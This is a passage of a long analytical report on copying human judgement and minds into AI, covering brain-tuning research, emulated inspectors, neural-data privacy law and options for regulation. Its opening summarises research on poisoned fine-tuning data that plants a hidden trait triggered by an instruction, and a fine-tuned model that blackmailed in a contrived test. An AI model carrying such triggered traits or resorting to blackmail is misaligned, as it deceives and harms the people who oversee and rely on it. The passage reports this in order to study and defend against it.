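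Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task and the unusual instruction always occur together, and training tends to link the bad trait to the task. Clean examples of a similar task break that link, so training links the trait to the instruction instead, and the trait stays hidden until someone uses that instruction.

Deleting suspicious examples is unreliable as well. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemini trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's answers. It had picked up some odd habits, including blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the original answers with a different model's removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data passed on the habit.

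Suppose that, in the invented case, a drug company secretly pays two of the 200 physicians to favour its drug, and both write their notes in a template that nobody else uses. Anyone who checked their records separately might find nothing strange. But the other 198 physicians' records could serve as the clean examples, and the component might learn to recommend the drug whenever that template appears. The laboratory should therefore test the model trained on the full mixture, using every template its customers have. Keeping ten separate modules would also help, because a module that recommended the drug far more often than the other nine would stand out.

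### The case for human parts

Some researchers argue that AI would be safer if it were more like people. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, observe that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope with new situations, explore the world without killing themselves, and understand what someone means when the words are ambiguous. They also cooperate, make laws and discourage each other from doing harm. All of this depends partly on how the brain works, so developers might be able to find the mechanisms behind it and build them into AI.

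Mineault and colleagues' proposals range from detailed brain simulations to working out the brain's reward signals. The proposal closest to the invented case is training AI on brain recordings. A model that learns only from what people say and do may reach the right answers by a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations. Recordings might show part of the process people used to reach the answer. Mineault and colleagues think recordings would be most useful where people can't explain what they are doing, as when a driver avoids an accident, or where behaviour may conceal something, such as malice or deceit.

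They set two conditions under which brain data would be worth collecting. Either it must contain something that behaviour doesn't reveal, or it must provide more information for the money. The second is difficult to meet. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. In the studies they collected, implanted electrodes decoded speech at up to 13.33 bits a second, fMRI decoded text at 6.95, and people spelling freely through EEG managed 1.31. (A faster EEG method relies on the brain's response to visual signals, which makes it less relevant to training AI.)

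At these rates, the laboratory's 2,000 hours of EEG would yield about 9.4 million bits, while 2,000 hours of the physicians talking would yield 281 million, or 30 times as much. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the EEG figure counts only messages that people sent deliberately, and the laboratory wants what the physicians noticed but didn't say. Still, it means the laboratory has to justify its recordings by the first condition.

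In 2024, Mineault and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet seen a clear demonstration of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to AI safety.

### Tests of brain-tuned models

The basic method, brain-tuning, comes from *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024). Moussa and colleagues used fMRI recordings of people listening to 27 stories, and trained speech models on 24 of the stories to predict each listener's brain activity from the audio. The tuned models relied less on simple features of the sound and did better on tasks that involve meaning. A later version, in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), learns from several listeners at once and needs a fifth as much fMRI data for each new person, which matters to any laboratory with only a few hours of recordings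 per person.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, ran a more demanding experiment. They used recordings from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, for about 40 minutes each, and six who had read stories from a radio programme. From each of three small language models they made three kinds of version:

- a brain-tuned version, which they trained to match the recordings
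- a brain-misaligned version, which they trained to lose information about the recordings without getting worse at predicting text
- a control, which had the same training as the misaligned version, but with the brain images in the wrong order

They compared the versions on more than 200 language tasks. Overall, the misaligned models did worse than the controls, and the brain-tuned models beat the controls in every combination of model and recordings. However, one pairing gave inconsistent results, and the original models, which had none of this training, sometimes did better than the brain-tuned ones. The experiment measured only language skill, so it can't show whether a brain-tuned model is more honest or less willing to cause harm.

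The clearest safety result comes from vision. Attackers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but software misidentifies it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that image-recognition models became harder to fool when trained to match recordings from seven successive areas of the human visual system, with later areas giving a larger benefit. These models also did better than models trained on random noise or on brain responses to the wrong pictures, so the benefit came from the brain data and not just from extra training. This kind of robustness matters for a self-driving car, but the result doesn't show whether brain data would make an AI's goals safer.

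Attempts to copy moral judgement have gone less well. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) describes training language models on fMRI scans of people who rated the morality of actions from 1 to 4. Mineault and colleagues call the results of such training null and suggest there may have been too little data.

Training on people's choices alone works somewhat better. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) trained language models on a small set of human decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models' choices became more like people's, and the models began to express indecision, as people do and the original models never did. They still failed to predict the human answer in a large share of cases. A model that matches people on easy choices but misses their finer distinctions could be risky, because its successes may lead people to trust it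 with hard decisions.

Brain-tuning may also improve AI's abilities faster than its safety. Better performance on language tasks is useful to any developer, including careless ones. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing ability, but so far most of the evidence on brain-tuned language models concerns ability.

### Which human traits to copy

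People are an odd standard for safety. Mineault and colleagues concede that humans wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. Even a copy of an exemplary person such as Gandhi might not be safe, because it could get some details wrong or behave differently in new circumstances. They propose copying only selected traits.

Selecting traits brings back the problem of separation, and some of the selected traits are also useful for bad purposes. One is theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants and intends. Whether a person uses it to help others or to choose a lie that will work depends on their motives and restraints, and a developer might copy the ability without these. Elliot's case is a warning, because he kept his intelligence after losing the feelings that used to guide it. A partial copy could therefore be more dangerous than either a complete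 person or an AI with no human parts.

Copying only the restraints would avoid this, but nobody has located them. The kidney experiment suggests that developers can copy some of the restraints' outward effects, which might be enough in ordinary cases but fail under pressure.

### Emulated people as trusted workers

A whole emulation would not have this problem, because copying the whole mind would also copy its restraints. Governments could choose people with long records of honesty, copy them, and have the copies inspect AI systems at a scale no human staff could match. Shulman recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations, partly so that human values survive the competition that follows.

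He also describes how emulations might let hostile states trust each other. Two countries want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors roam its territory. Instead, they send joint teams that include copies loyal to each side. The teams run inside open-source software that protects them from tampering, and can send only short, public messages. After each inspection, they return to an earlier saved state and forget everything they saw. This lets them report a violation without carrying home military secrets.

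This is an ingenious use of copying, and the mixed teams matter. Suppose each honest-looking candidate has a 5 per cent chance of being secretly corruptible. Among 100 different inspectors, about five will be corruptible, and the others can expose them. With 100 copies of one person, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 are corruptible. Copying makes inspectors easier to test, but it removes the protection of having different people. The tests would also involve deceiving and deleting many copies, much as OpenMind did with Emma.

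An emulation might also be less faithful than it looks. Ordinary drugs can alter mood, memory and judgement through small changes in brain chemistry. If developers got the chemistry of learning slightly wrong, the copy might pass every test on its first day but behave like a different person a year later.

The most serious objection is that emulation would probably come too late. Schons doesn't expect a human emulation until the late 2040s, and the first would be a generic mind, not a particular person anyone had reason to trust. AI can already carry out long research projects, as Claude did for Balcells Obeso and colleagues.

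Advanced AI could speed up emulation by tracing neurons in scans and designing experiments, but some of the work would still take time. Researchers would have to grow neurons to learn how their connections change with experience, try the whole method on a mouse, and then slice and photograph a human brain. Several of these stages have to happen in order. Any AI powerful enough to keep emulation on schedule would also exist before the emulations that were supposed to supervise it.

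Emulated supervisors could arrive in time if governments stopped developing more powerful AI and waited. Suppose emulation would take two years from the start of such a pause, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that the pause collapses. The chance that it lasts long enough is:

0.95²⁴ ≈ 29 per cent

Finishing six months sooner would raise this to about 40 per cent. Early research on emulation could therefore have some value as preparation for a pause. Without a pause, a government that wants trustworthy people to oversee AI would do better to hire living people, who cost far less and whose records it can check.

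## Which existing laws apply

No country appears to have a law about copying part of a person's mind into an AI, but many laws cover parts of the process. A lawyer advising the laboratory would go through the physicians' project in order: collecting the data, training on it, running the component in hospitals and selling it.

### Recording the physicians' brains

Four American states amended their privacy laws in 2024 and 2025 to define neural data. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) shows that each state defined it differently.

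| State | What counts | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2025 | information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" | anything "inferred from nonneural information", such as a mood that software guesses from typing |
| Colorado, since August 2024 | information from "the measurement of the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems" | recordings that nobody uses, or means to use, to identify the person |
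| Connecticut, since July 2026 | information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system" | signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord |
| Montana, since October 2025 | measurements of either system, and data "associated with neural activity" | physical effects such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate |

The physicians' EEG recordings measure brain activity, so they fit the basic description in all four states' laws, but the laboratory might not be covered by any of them. Colorado's law doesn't apply because the laboratory isn't using the recordings to identify anyone. Montana's duties apply only to organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. California gives sensitive information extra protection only when a business uses it to infer characteristics about a person. The laboratory could argue that it is learning about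 diagnosis, not about the physicians, but this argument is weak because it wants to learn how they think.

Connecticut's law applies even to small companies if they control sensitive data, according to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025). But Connecticut and Colorado both exclude people acting in an employment context, so their laws would probably not cover sessions that a hospital arranges for its staff. California's law does cover employees.

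Where these laws apply, their requirements differ. Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025) contrasts California, where people have to opt out, with Colorado, where companies must refresh consent every 24 months. Montana forbids a business to give someone's neural data to their employer without express consent. That rule would help a physician whose EEG showed signs of epilepsy, if the laboratory also handled genetic data.

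California, Colorado and Connecticut define neural data as data from measuring nervous system activity. A connectome made for brain emulation would probably not qualify, because it records structure rather than activity, even though it is the most detailed record of a brain that anyone knows how to make. Colorado's wider category of "biological data" includes data on the composition of a person's nervous system, but again only for identification purposes.

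California's newest rule is much stricter. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or recognise an employee's emotional state. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), makes no exception for employees who agree. A surveillance tool is any device that collects employee data by means other than a person watching, so a sensor cap plausibly qualifies.

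The laboratory could argue that it doesn't employ the physicians, but the statute also covers anyone who controls a person's hours or working conditions, directly or through an agent. It could also argue that a plain EEG recorder that only stores signals doesn't use AI when it collects them, even if engineers later train an AI on them. No court has ruled on either argument. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, so recording 50 Californian physicians for five sessions each would cost up to $125,000 if each session counted as one violation. Courts can also halt the recording and award punitive damages, which should worry the laboratory more.

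Two more states acted in 2026. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognises rights to "mental and neural data privacy", to change one's mind about neurotechnology, and to protection from unauthorised alteration of "mental functions critical to personality". The last right is the closest any state has come to addressing forced merging. But the act sets no penalty and defines none of its terms, leaving an advisory council to propose definitions by 15 January 2027. An earlier version would have let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026).

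Delaware's governor signed a law on 2 September that requires opt-in consent for neural data from January 2027. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, the law also treats inferences from ordinary data as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal something in a protected category, such as a pregnancy. This partly answers an objection in Solove's *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that neural-data laws miss how much other data can reveal about a mind. The law does little for the physicians, because it also excludes people acting as employees.

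### Federal, Chilean and international rules on brain data

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive practices case by case, including those involving neural data, but cannot regulate medical devices. A company that collected EEG for "research use" and then sold a product built on it would be a reasonable target for the FTC. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers neural data from medical care. The physicians are not patients in these sessions, so HIPAA probably doesn't protect their recordings.

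The MIND Act, a bill in Congress, would come closer to the subject. It would give the FTC a year to study the matter and report to Congress, but would not regulate companies directly. The bill, printed in full in Congressional Record (2025), defines neural data as "information obtained by measuring the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous system" through neurotechnology. It also covers "other related data", such as eye movements, voice and other behaviour that can reveal a mental state. The FTC would have to recommend standards for "computational models of the brain" and consider a separate form of consent for using data to build them. No enacted American law on neural data mentions such models. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

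Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require the law to protect brain activity and information from it. One of the senators behind the amendment, Guido Girardi, was later the first person to win a case under it. He had bought an Insight headset from the American company Emotiv. Thomson Reuters' *Protección de neuroderechos* (2023) describes it as a wireless band whose sensors gather data on movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he complained that it would keep them for scientific and historical research even after he closed his account, according to a summary of the case by Mexico's Supreme Court (2025).

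A lower court rejected his claim, but on 9 August 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court (2023) reversed that decision and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It held that a company needs a person's express consent before it reuses such data for research. Girardi had agreed to use a product, and his data was then used in research. The physicians' position is almost the reverse, because they agreed to research and their data may end up in a product. The court's reasoning suggests that consent to one use doesn't cover the other.

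The ruling is a limited precedent. It concerned recordings, not a model trained on them. Critics in Chile also objected that the court overrode the health authority's view of how to classify the device. A bill to set out the details of the amendment was still pending in 2026, according to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (2026).

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. UNESCO describes it as the first global standard in the field. It is broader than the state laws because it covers other data that can reveal mental states as well as neural data. But it isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, so a physician couldn't sue under it.

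### Taking the work records

The hospitals' records fall under older and stronger laws, which mostly protect the patients. In the United States, a hospital that wants to share notes for research must get each patient's authorisation, get a waiver from a review board, or remove identifying details. Under HIPAA's standard method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and most dates. Diagnoses can stay in the records, so patients with very rare illnesses could remain recognisable.

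The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers the physicians. It applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whatever its source. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that written exam answers are the candidate's personal data, partly because they can reflect a person's "intellect, thought processes, and judgment". Physicians who work through old cases for the laboratory are giving much the same kind of answers.

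The laboratory therefore needs a legal basis for using each physician's records. Consent may not be valid, because EU regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer. The laboratory could claim a legitimate interest instead, but physicians can object, and it has to show that its interest outweighs theirs. Either way, it must tell physicians what it will use their records for, and "research use" doesn't describe a commercial product.

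The GDPR has no category for neural data. EEG recordings count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, if they reveal something about a person's health, as they easily can. Patients' medical notes always count as health data, so the laboratory needs the patients' explicit consent or a research exemption under EU or national law. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space regulation will also let public bodies issue permits for training medical AI on health records. Patients will be able to opt out of this use of their records. The permits won't cover the laboratory's obligations to the physicians.

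China's Personal Information Protection Law also covers work records. Fan Wei, a law professor in 刘's China Youth Daily article, stresses that employers who collect data on how people work must get informed consent and take no more than they need. The law lets employers process data without consent when necessary for managing staff under properly adopted workplace rules, but training a replacement for someone who has left is hard to describe as managing that person.

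### Who has rights in a skill

All of these laws control information about people. They don't help a physician who doesn't mind about her privacy but objects to losing her advantage at work.

Trade-secret law gives little help to a physician whose judgement is copied into an AI system. A trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A physician who has practised openly beside colleagues for thirty years meets neither condition, even if she could never explain how she reaches her judgements. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets protects workers' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment", so a hospital can't stop her from using her judgement in another job. But the directive gives her no right to stop the hospital from keeping a copy. The laboratory that makes the copy can keep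 the finished component secret and protect it as a trade secret of its own.

Copyright also offers employees little protection. In the United States, the employer normally owns the copyright in an employee's notes, and that copyright covers the wording of a note but not the method of diagnosis behind it.

Likeness laws protect how a person looks and sounds. California's AB 2602, in force since 2025, voids certain contract terms that let a company use a digital replica of someone in place of work they would have done in person. Willkie's *California Enacts 17 AI Bills in 2024* (2024) explains that the law applies when the term doesn't specifically describe the intended uses and the person negotiated without a lawyer or union. The firm expects the law to reach well beyond actors, for example to corporate training videos. The law would cover a talking avatar of a physician but not a module that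 produces her diagnoses in plain text, because a digital replica has to be recognisable as someone's voice or appearance. California updated its likeness laws again in September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which presents the change as a response to deepfakes.

The laboratory would also need a physician's permission to use her name in advertising, so it can sell what it learned from her more easily than it can name her as the source.

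China is a partial exception. Chen Bing, another professor in 刘's article, suggests that a close imitation of an employee could infringe their personality rights if it exploits or demeans their personal traits. A 2024 judgment by the Beijing Internet Court is consistent with this view. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a company, which later supplied the recordings for an AI voice that listeners could recognise as hers. The court held that owning the copyright in the recordings did not entitle the company to permit an AI copy of her voice. By analogy, owning a physician's notes might not entitle a hospital to permit an AI copy of her, although a voice is much easier to recognise than a style of diagnosis.

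China's internet regulator also published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. They cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and way of speaking to interact emotionally with users. That would include a chatbot of a dead relative and perhaps a chatty copy of a former colleague, but not a purely diagnostic module. The final rules may differ from the draft.

### When only the weights are left

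If the laboratory deletes every recording and note after training and keeps only the component's weights, the physicians and patients may still have rights, depending largely on whether the weights count as information about them.

California's legislature nearly settled whether model weights can be personal information. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, a draft of AB 1008 listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the forms that personal information can take. The version that became law in 2024 refers instead to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The industry association CCIA (2024) called even this wording inaccurate and misleading, and complained that the bill didn't define an AI system. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, also finds the text ambiguous.

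In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, said that whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that data from it or obtain the data by asking it questions. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use.

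Three versions of the component would fare differently under these rules:

- One answers requests such as "what would Dr Okafor do here?" Its output is information about a named physician, so she keeps her rights in both places.
- One sometimes repeats a passage from a patient's notes. If the passage identifies the patient, the patient has rights over the model, but the physicians may not.
- One blends 20 physicians and returns only a list of likely illnesses. Nobody can trace an answer to any of them, so the physicians' rights probably end when the laboratory deletes its records.

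The laboratory plans to build the third. Blending is good privacy practice, but here it also removes the physicians' legal control over a component that may do their work as well as they do. Data protection law can't easily fix this, because it protects information about a person, and the blended skill no longer identifies anyone. Regulators can still punish the laboratory if it gathered the records unlawfully, whatever it did with them later.

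Using EEG in training makes little difference to which laws apply. The sponsors of the first state laws meant to protect neural data itself, not to regulate an AI that uses it, according to Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025). A model's weights are also several steps removed from a measurement of anyone's nervous system. A physician could argue that the weights are still information "generated by" measuring her brain, but that reading would cover everything a company learned from a recording, so a court would probably look for a narrower one.

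Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The engineers could break this ban if they use software to find the moments in each EEG session when a physician felt afraid of missing something. This depends on whether EEG counts as biometric data, which seems likely under the Act's broad definition. The medical exception probably doesn't cover improving a medical product, since it is meant for things like treatment. Marking moments of attention is safer, because attention isn't an emotion. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, but the laboratory plans to sell its product. For a large company, fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

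### Running it in a hospital

Laws on medical AI focus on the patient being treated. California's governor signed a group of these laws on 30 September 2026. They allow licensed providers to use their own professional judgement when AI tools are part of patient care, and require developers of clinical tools to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. The physicians' records may undercount heart problems in women, in which case the laboratory would have to take such steps.

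The ordinary diagnosticians who could lose work also get some protection. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that employers who already have to give notice of mass layoffs must now state when AI wholly or substantially caused them. Another law stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. A hospital that wanted to dismiss the doctors who overrule the AI most often would need a person to support the decision with other information. Neither law gives displaced diagnosticians a share of the savings.

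### Selling it

The laboratory needs medical device approval before selling the component in the EU, because the component is used for diagnosis. A device that requires outside assessment is also "high-risk" under the AI Act, so its developer has to examine the training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by a year, so the laboratory should check the date before launch.

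Separate duties apply if the laboratory's base model is general-purpose. Since August 2025, developers placing such models on the EU market have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The summary describes sources in general terms and doesn't have to name the physicians. Models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, and their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. This threshold doesn't take into account where a skill came from, so a small module copied from a person without permission could fall well below it.

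In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. This component would probably not qualify, because the laboratory wants it to detect things that even the source physicians couldn't explain.

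In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, describes the outcome as licensing in practice. The government could use this power to delay a host system that seemed dangerous, but neither measure requires anybody's consent to having a skill built into it.

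### The copy itself

No existing law protects the component for its own sake, so OpenMind could run its tests on Emma today without breaking any law that exists for her benefit. Legally, the component is property or a file containing a trade secret. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Animal-research rules don't apply either, since the EU's directive protects only live vertebrates and animals such as octopuses, which excludes an emulated mouse.

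Data protection law could even be used against a copied mind. If a company scanned a living man's brain and ran the emulation, the memories in it would be information about him, so under the GDPR he could withdraw his consent and ask for the data to be erased. In Chalmers's example, BioDave (the original) might have a legal right to have DigiDave (the copy) deleted, and DigiDave would have no right to be heard. The GDPR covers only living people, so it would stop applying once BioDave died. DigiDave would then be safe from such an erasure request, but the computer's owner could do what they liked with him.

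### What the laboratory must do, and what the law leaves open

| Step | Law | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting EEG | state neural-data laws | consent or a right to opt out, depending on the state | employees in several states; wiring maps of dead brains |
| | California's AB 1883, from January 2027 | no AI surveillance tools that collect employees' neural data, even with consent | recorders without AI; recording by someone who isn't an employer |
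| | Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling | express consent before reuse in research | models already trained on the data |
| | MIND Act; UNESCO recommendation | nothing binding on the laboratory | everything, until governments act on them |
| Collecting records | HIPAA | authorisation, a waiver or removal of identifiers | the physicians; patients whose illness identifies them |
| | GDPR; China's personal information law | a legal basis, a stated purpose and no more data than necessary | payment for a skill |
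| Copying the skill | trade-secret and copyright law | respect for the hospital's secrets and ownership of its notes | the physician's claim to her own know-how |
| | likeness and digital-replica laws | permission to use a name, face or voice | judgement that arrives without them |
| Training | EU AI Act | no inferring of emotions at work from biometric data | attention, suspicion and other states that aren't emotions |
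| | GDPR; California's AB 1008 | rights over a model that can reveal personal data | blended weights that reveal nobody |
| Running | California's 2026 laws on clinical tools and work | respect for doctors' judgement, steps against bias, notice of layoffs due to AI | compensation for people whose work disappears |
| Selling | EU device law and AI Act; FDA rules | evidence of safety, plus documentation and oversight in the EU | whether the source person agreed |
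| | US practice on frontier models | early access for the government, in principle voluntary | where a model's abilities came from |
| Keeping or deleting the copy | none | nothing for the copy's own sake | its welfare, if it has any |

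## Whether the rules should be strict

Under existing law, the laboratory can collect its records, blend 20 physicians into each module, delete the recordings and owe those physicians nothing more. A legislature that objects to this has to decide how much to forbid. The table lists the options from strictest to loosest.

| Option | How it works | Effect on the physicians' project |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | nobody may copy part of a person's mind into an AI, even with consent | the project stops, though the laboratory might train on the same hospital records and say it was studying patients |
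| Moratorium | a ban with an end date, or a condition for lifting it | the project waits, and some physicians retire or die before anyone can ask them again |
| Licensing | a regulator must approve each project before the developer builds or sells anything | the laboratory has to pass tests first, which a smaller competitor might not be able to afford |
| Consent and data rights, with liability | developers may copy willing people, but must pay for any harm | the laboratory asks all 200 physicians again, names the product and leaves out anyone who refuses |
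| No special rule | only privacy, employment and medical device law apply | the laboratory corrects its consent forms and goes ahead |

A legislature could set different rules for different kinds of copying. It could ban running part of an emulated human brain, but require only consent when a developer trains a module on work records.

Liability would help patients more than physicians. A patient whom the AI misdiagnosed can show an injury, but few physicians could prove that they lost a particular job because of a module containing a twentieth of their judgement.

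### The case for strict rules

Strict rules make most sense where mistakes are permanent, and a company can't recall a file that strangers have copied. Bostrom and Shulman advise societies not to make too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. In The Regulatory Review's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno suggests that AI companies should have to assess the implications before taking critical steps, much as reviewers examine a drug trial before it starts. A government agency could verify that they had done so. Moreno wants the review to come first because "a recall may be beside the point" once a machine has surpassed human intelligence.

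A laboratory can delete the modules it trains as long as it keeps them on its own computers. The damage becomes hard to reverse only when copies of the modules, or large numbers of their answers, leave the laboratory. This is a reason to have strict rules for release and fairly relaxed ones for experiments.

Competition is another reason for strictness, because it can make people consent to something that leaves them all worse off. Suppose the laboratory offers each of the 200 physicians $20,000, and the finished component will reduce each one's future income by $50,000. If they all sign, each ends up $30,000 worse off. But a physician who refuses alone loses the full $50,000, because the other 199 sets of records are enough to build the component. So each physician signs, although they would all prefer that nobody did.

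A ban would solve this problem, but so would letting the physicians negotiate as a group, since they could then hold out for more than $50,000 each. Group negotiation also suits a physician who is about to retire and has no future income to lose, whereas a ban would stop her from selling at any price. Neither measure would protect the ordinary diagnosticians if an AI with no copied parts could do their work.

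Copying also multiplies mistakes. Suppose the component has a flaw that harms one patient in 10,000. A physician with the same flaw who sees 2,000 patients a year would harm one patient every five years. If 1,000 hospitals each use the component on 50,000 patients a year, it harms 5,000 people annually. Copying multiplies the benefits too, and one correction can reach every hospital overnight. The regulator could therefore limit the component to 20 hospitals at first. At the same rate, the flaw would harm about 100 of their million patients in the first year, which is probably enough for someone to notice the pattern before the other 980 hospitals join.

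The last argument concerns minds inside the AI. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison and mistreat a digital mind within a single computer, where nobody else would see it. They suggest something like child protective services for these minds. They also want governments to regulate who may create them, because a company may not have a parent's instincts towards what it makes.

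They aren't arguing for a ban, though, since they also want superintelligent digital minds to exist and do well. A rule to protect minds has to apply only where there is a reasonable chance of finding one, which excludes the laboratory's module. Inspectors who had to search every computer running something similar would intrude on many people and have less time for the first brain emulations.

### A moratorium until 2050

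The best-known proposal for a pause comes from the German philosopher Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*. It would ban, worldwide and until 2050, all research that aims at "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in machines, or that knowingly risks producing it. The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be huge and irreversible.
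2. Conscious machines could bring about such an increase. They might come to outnumber humans, and there is no theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as to nervous systems, so nobody can calculate the risk.
3. Anyone who wants to prevent this should also want to reduce the ignorance, so governments should fund research into what suffering is.

The date is provisional. Better knowledge could end the ban before 2050 or extend it.

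Metzinger also sets out four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must be able to have states it would rather avoid. And it must experience those states as simply real, without recognising them as representations it has produced. Preventing any one of these would prevent suffering. In principle, a regulator could replace the ban with a design standard requiring that at least one condition is not met, but only if somebody could test for the conditions, and nobody has a reliable test even for consciousness. Companies may also have a reason to build systems that fail the standard. Metzinger thinks suffering could make an AI learn faster by giving it a motive it can't switch off.

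How much the moratorium would stop depends on the word "knowingly". The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought it very likely that a brain simulation could be conscious, so anyone who ran a human brain emulation would knowingly be taking the risk. But they thought a machine-learning system was more likely to become conscious first. If their estimates count as knowledge, the moratorium would cover much of today's AI industry. A percentage threshold would narrow it, but is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody can calculate the risk.

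Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument a category error, which means giving something a property that only another kind of thing can have, as in "the number two is blue". Krzanowski says Metzinger takes a fact about real animals, applies it to imaginary machines, and demands action in the real world. He also says Metzinger assumes that any conscious machine would suffer as people do.

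This is unfair to Metzinger, who allows that there could still be no conscious machines centuries from now, and that machines might suffer in ways humans can't comprehend. The four conditions also imply that a machine could be conscious without being able to suffer. The argument for the moratorium depends only on the claim that artificial suffering is possible. But Krzanowski is right that a mere possibility is weak support for a worldwide ban, since people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any line of research. He accepts the proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

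Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, decline to endorse the moratorium because research on machine consciousness can prevent harm as well as cause it. They prefer that research organisations make voluntary public commitments about their aims, their procedures and what they publish. Metzinger partly agrees, and admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

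*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) raises a different problem in that consciousness might emerge by accident in systems that companies built for other purposes. According to the paper, companies are unlikely to give up a strategic advantage on their own, which counts against voluntary commitments even more than against a legal ban. The paper adds that researchers may have to run harmful tests to find out whether a system is conscious, and would then learn too late that they should have protected it. It proposes graduated protection, with more safeguards for systems that are more likely to be conscious.

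A narrower moratorium would avoid most of these difficulties. Governments could ban anyone from running an emulation of a whole human brain, or of a large part of one, until regulators agree on how to look after it. Lawyers could define such a ban fairly easily. It would disrupt almost nothing today, because nobody can run such an emulation and companies have not yet built businesses that depend on doing so. It would not protect a language model that became conscious by accident, so that case needs the graduated approach.

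### The case for loose rules

Anyone with a colleague's chat logs can already make a skill file, so the common objection that the technology is too remote for special rules applies to emulation but not to behavioural copying. Bostrom and Shulman add that advanced AI could speed up innovation so much that regulators need to be in place beforehand. But legislators who write rules early may describe the wrong thing. Several states' neural-data laws, for instance, probably leave out wiring maps. An early law should therefore include a date on which the legislature has to review its definitions.

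Definitions are a harder problem. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, wants the public to resist merging with AI, but grants that people have combined themselves with technology since the first stone tools. Pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease are recent examples. Torres distinguishes technologies that improve human life from those that would turn people into something else. The distinction is morally reasonable, but a court could not easily apply it to a particular implant.

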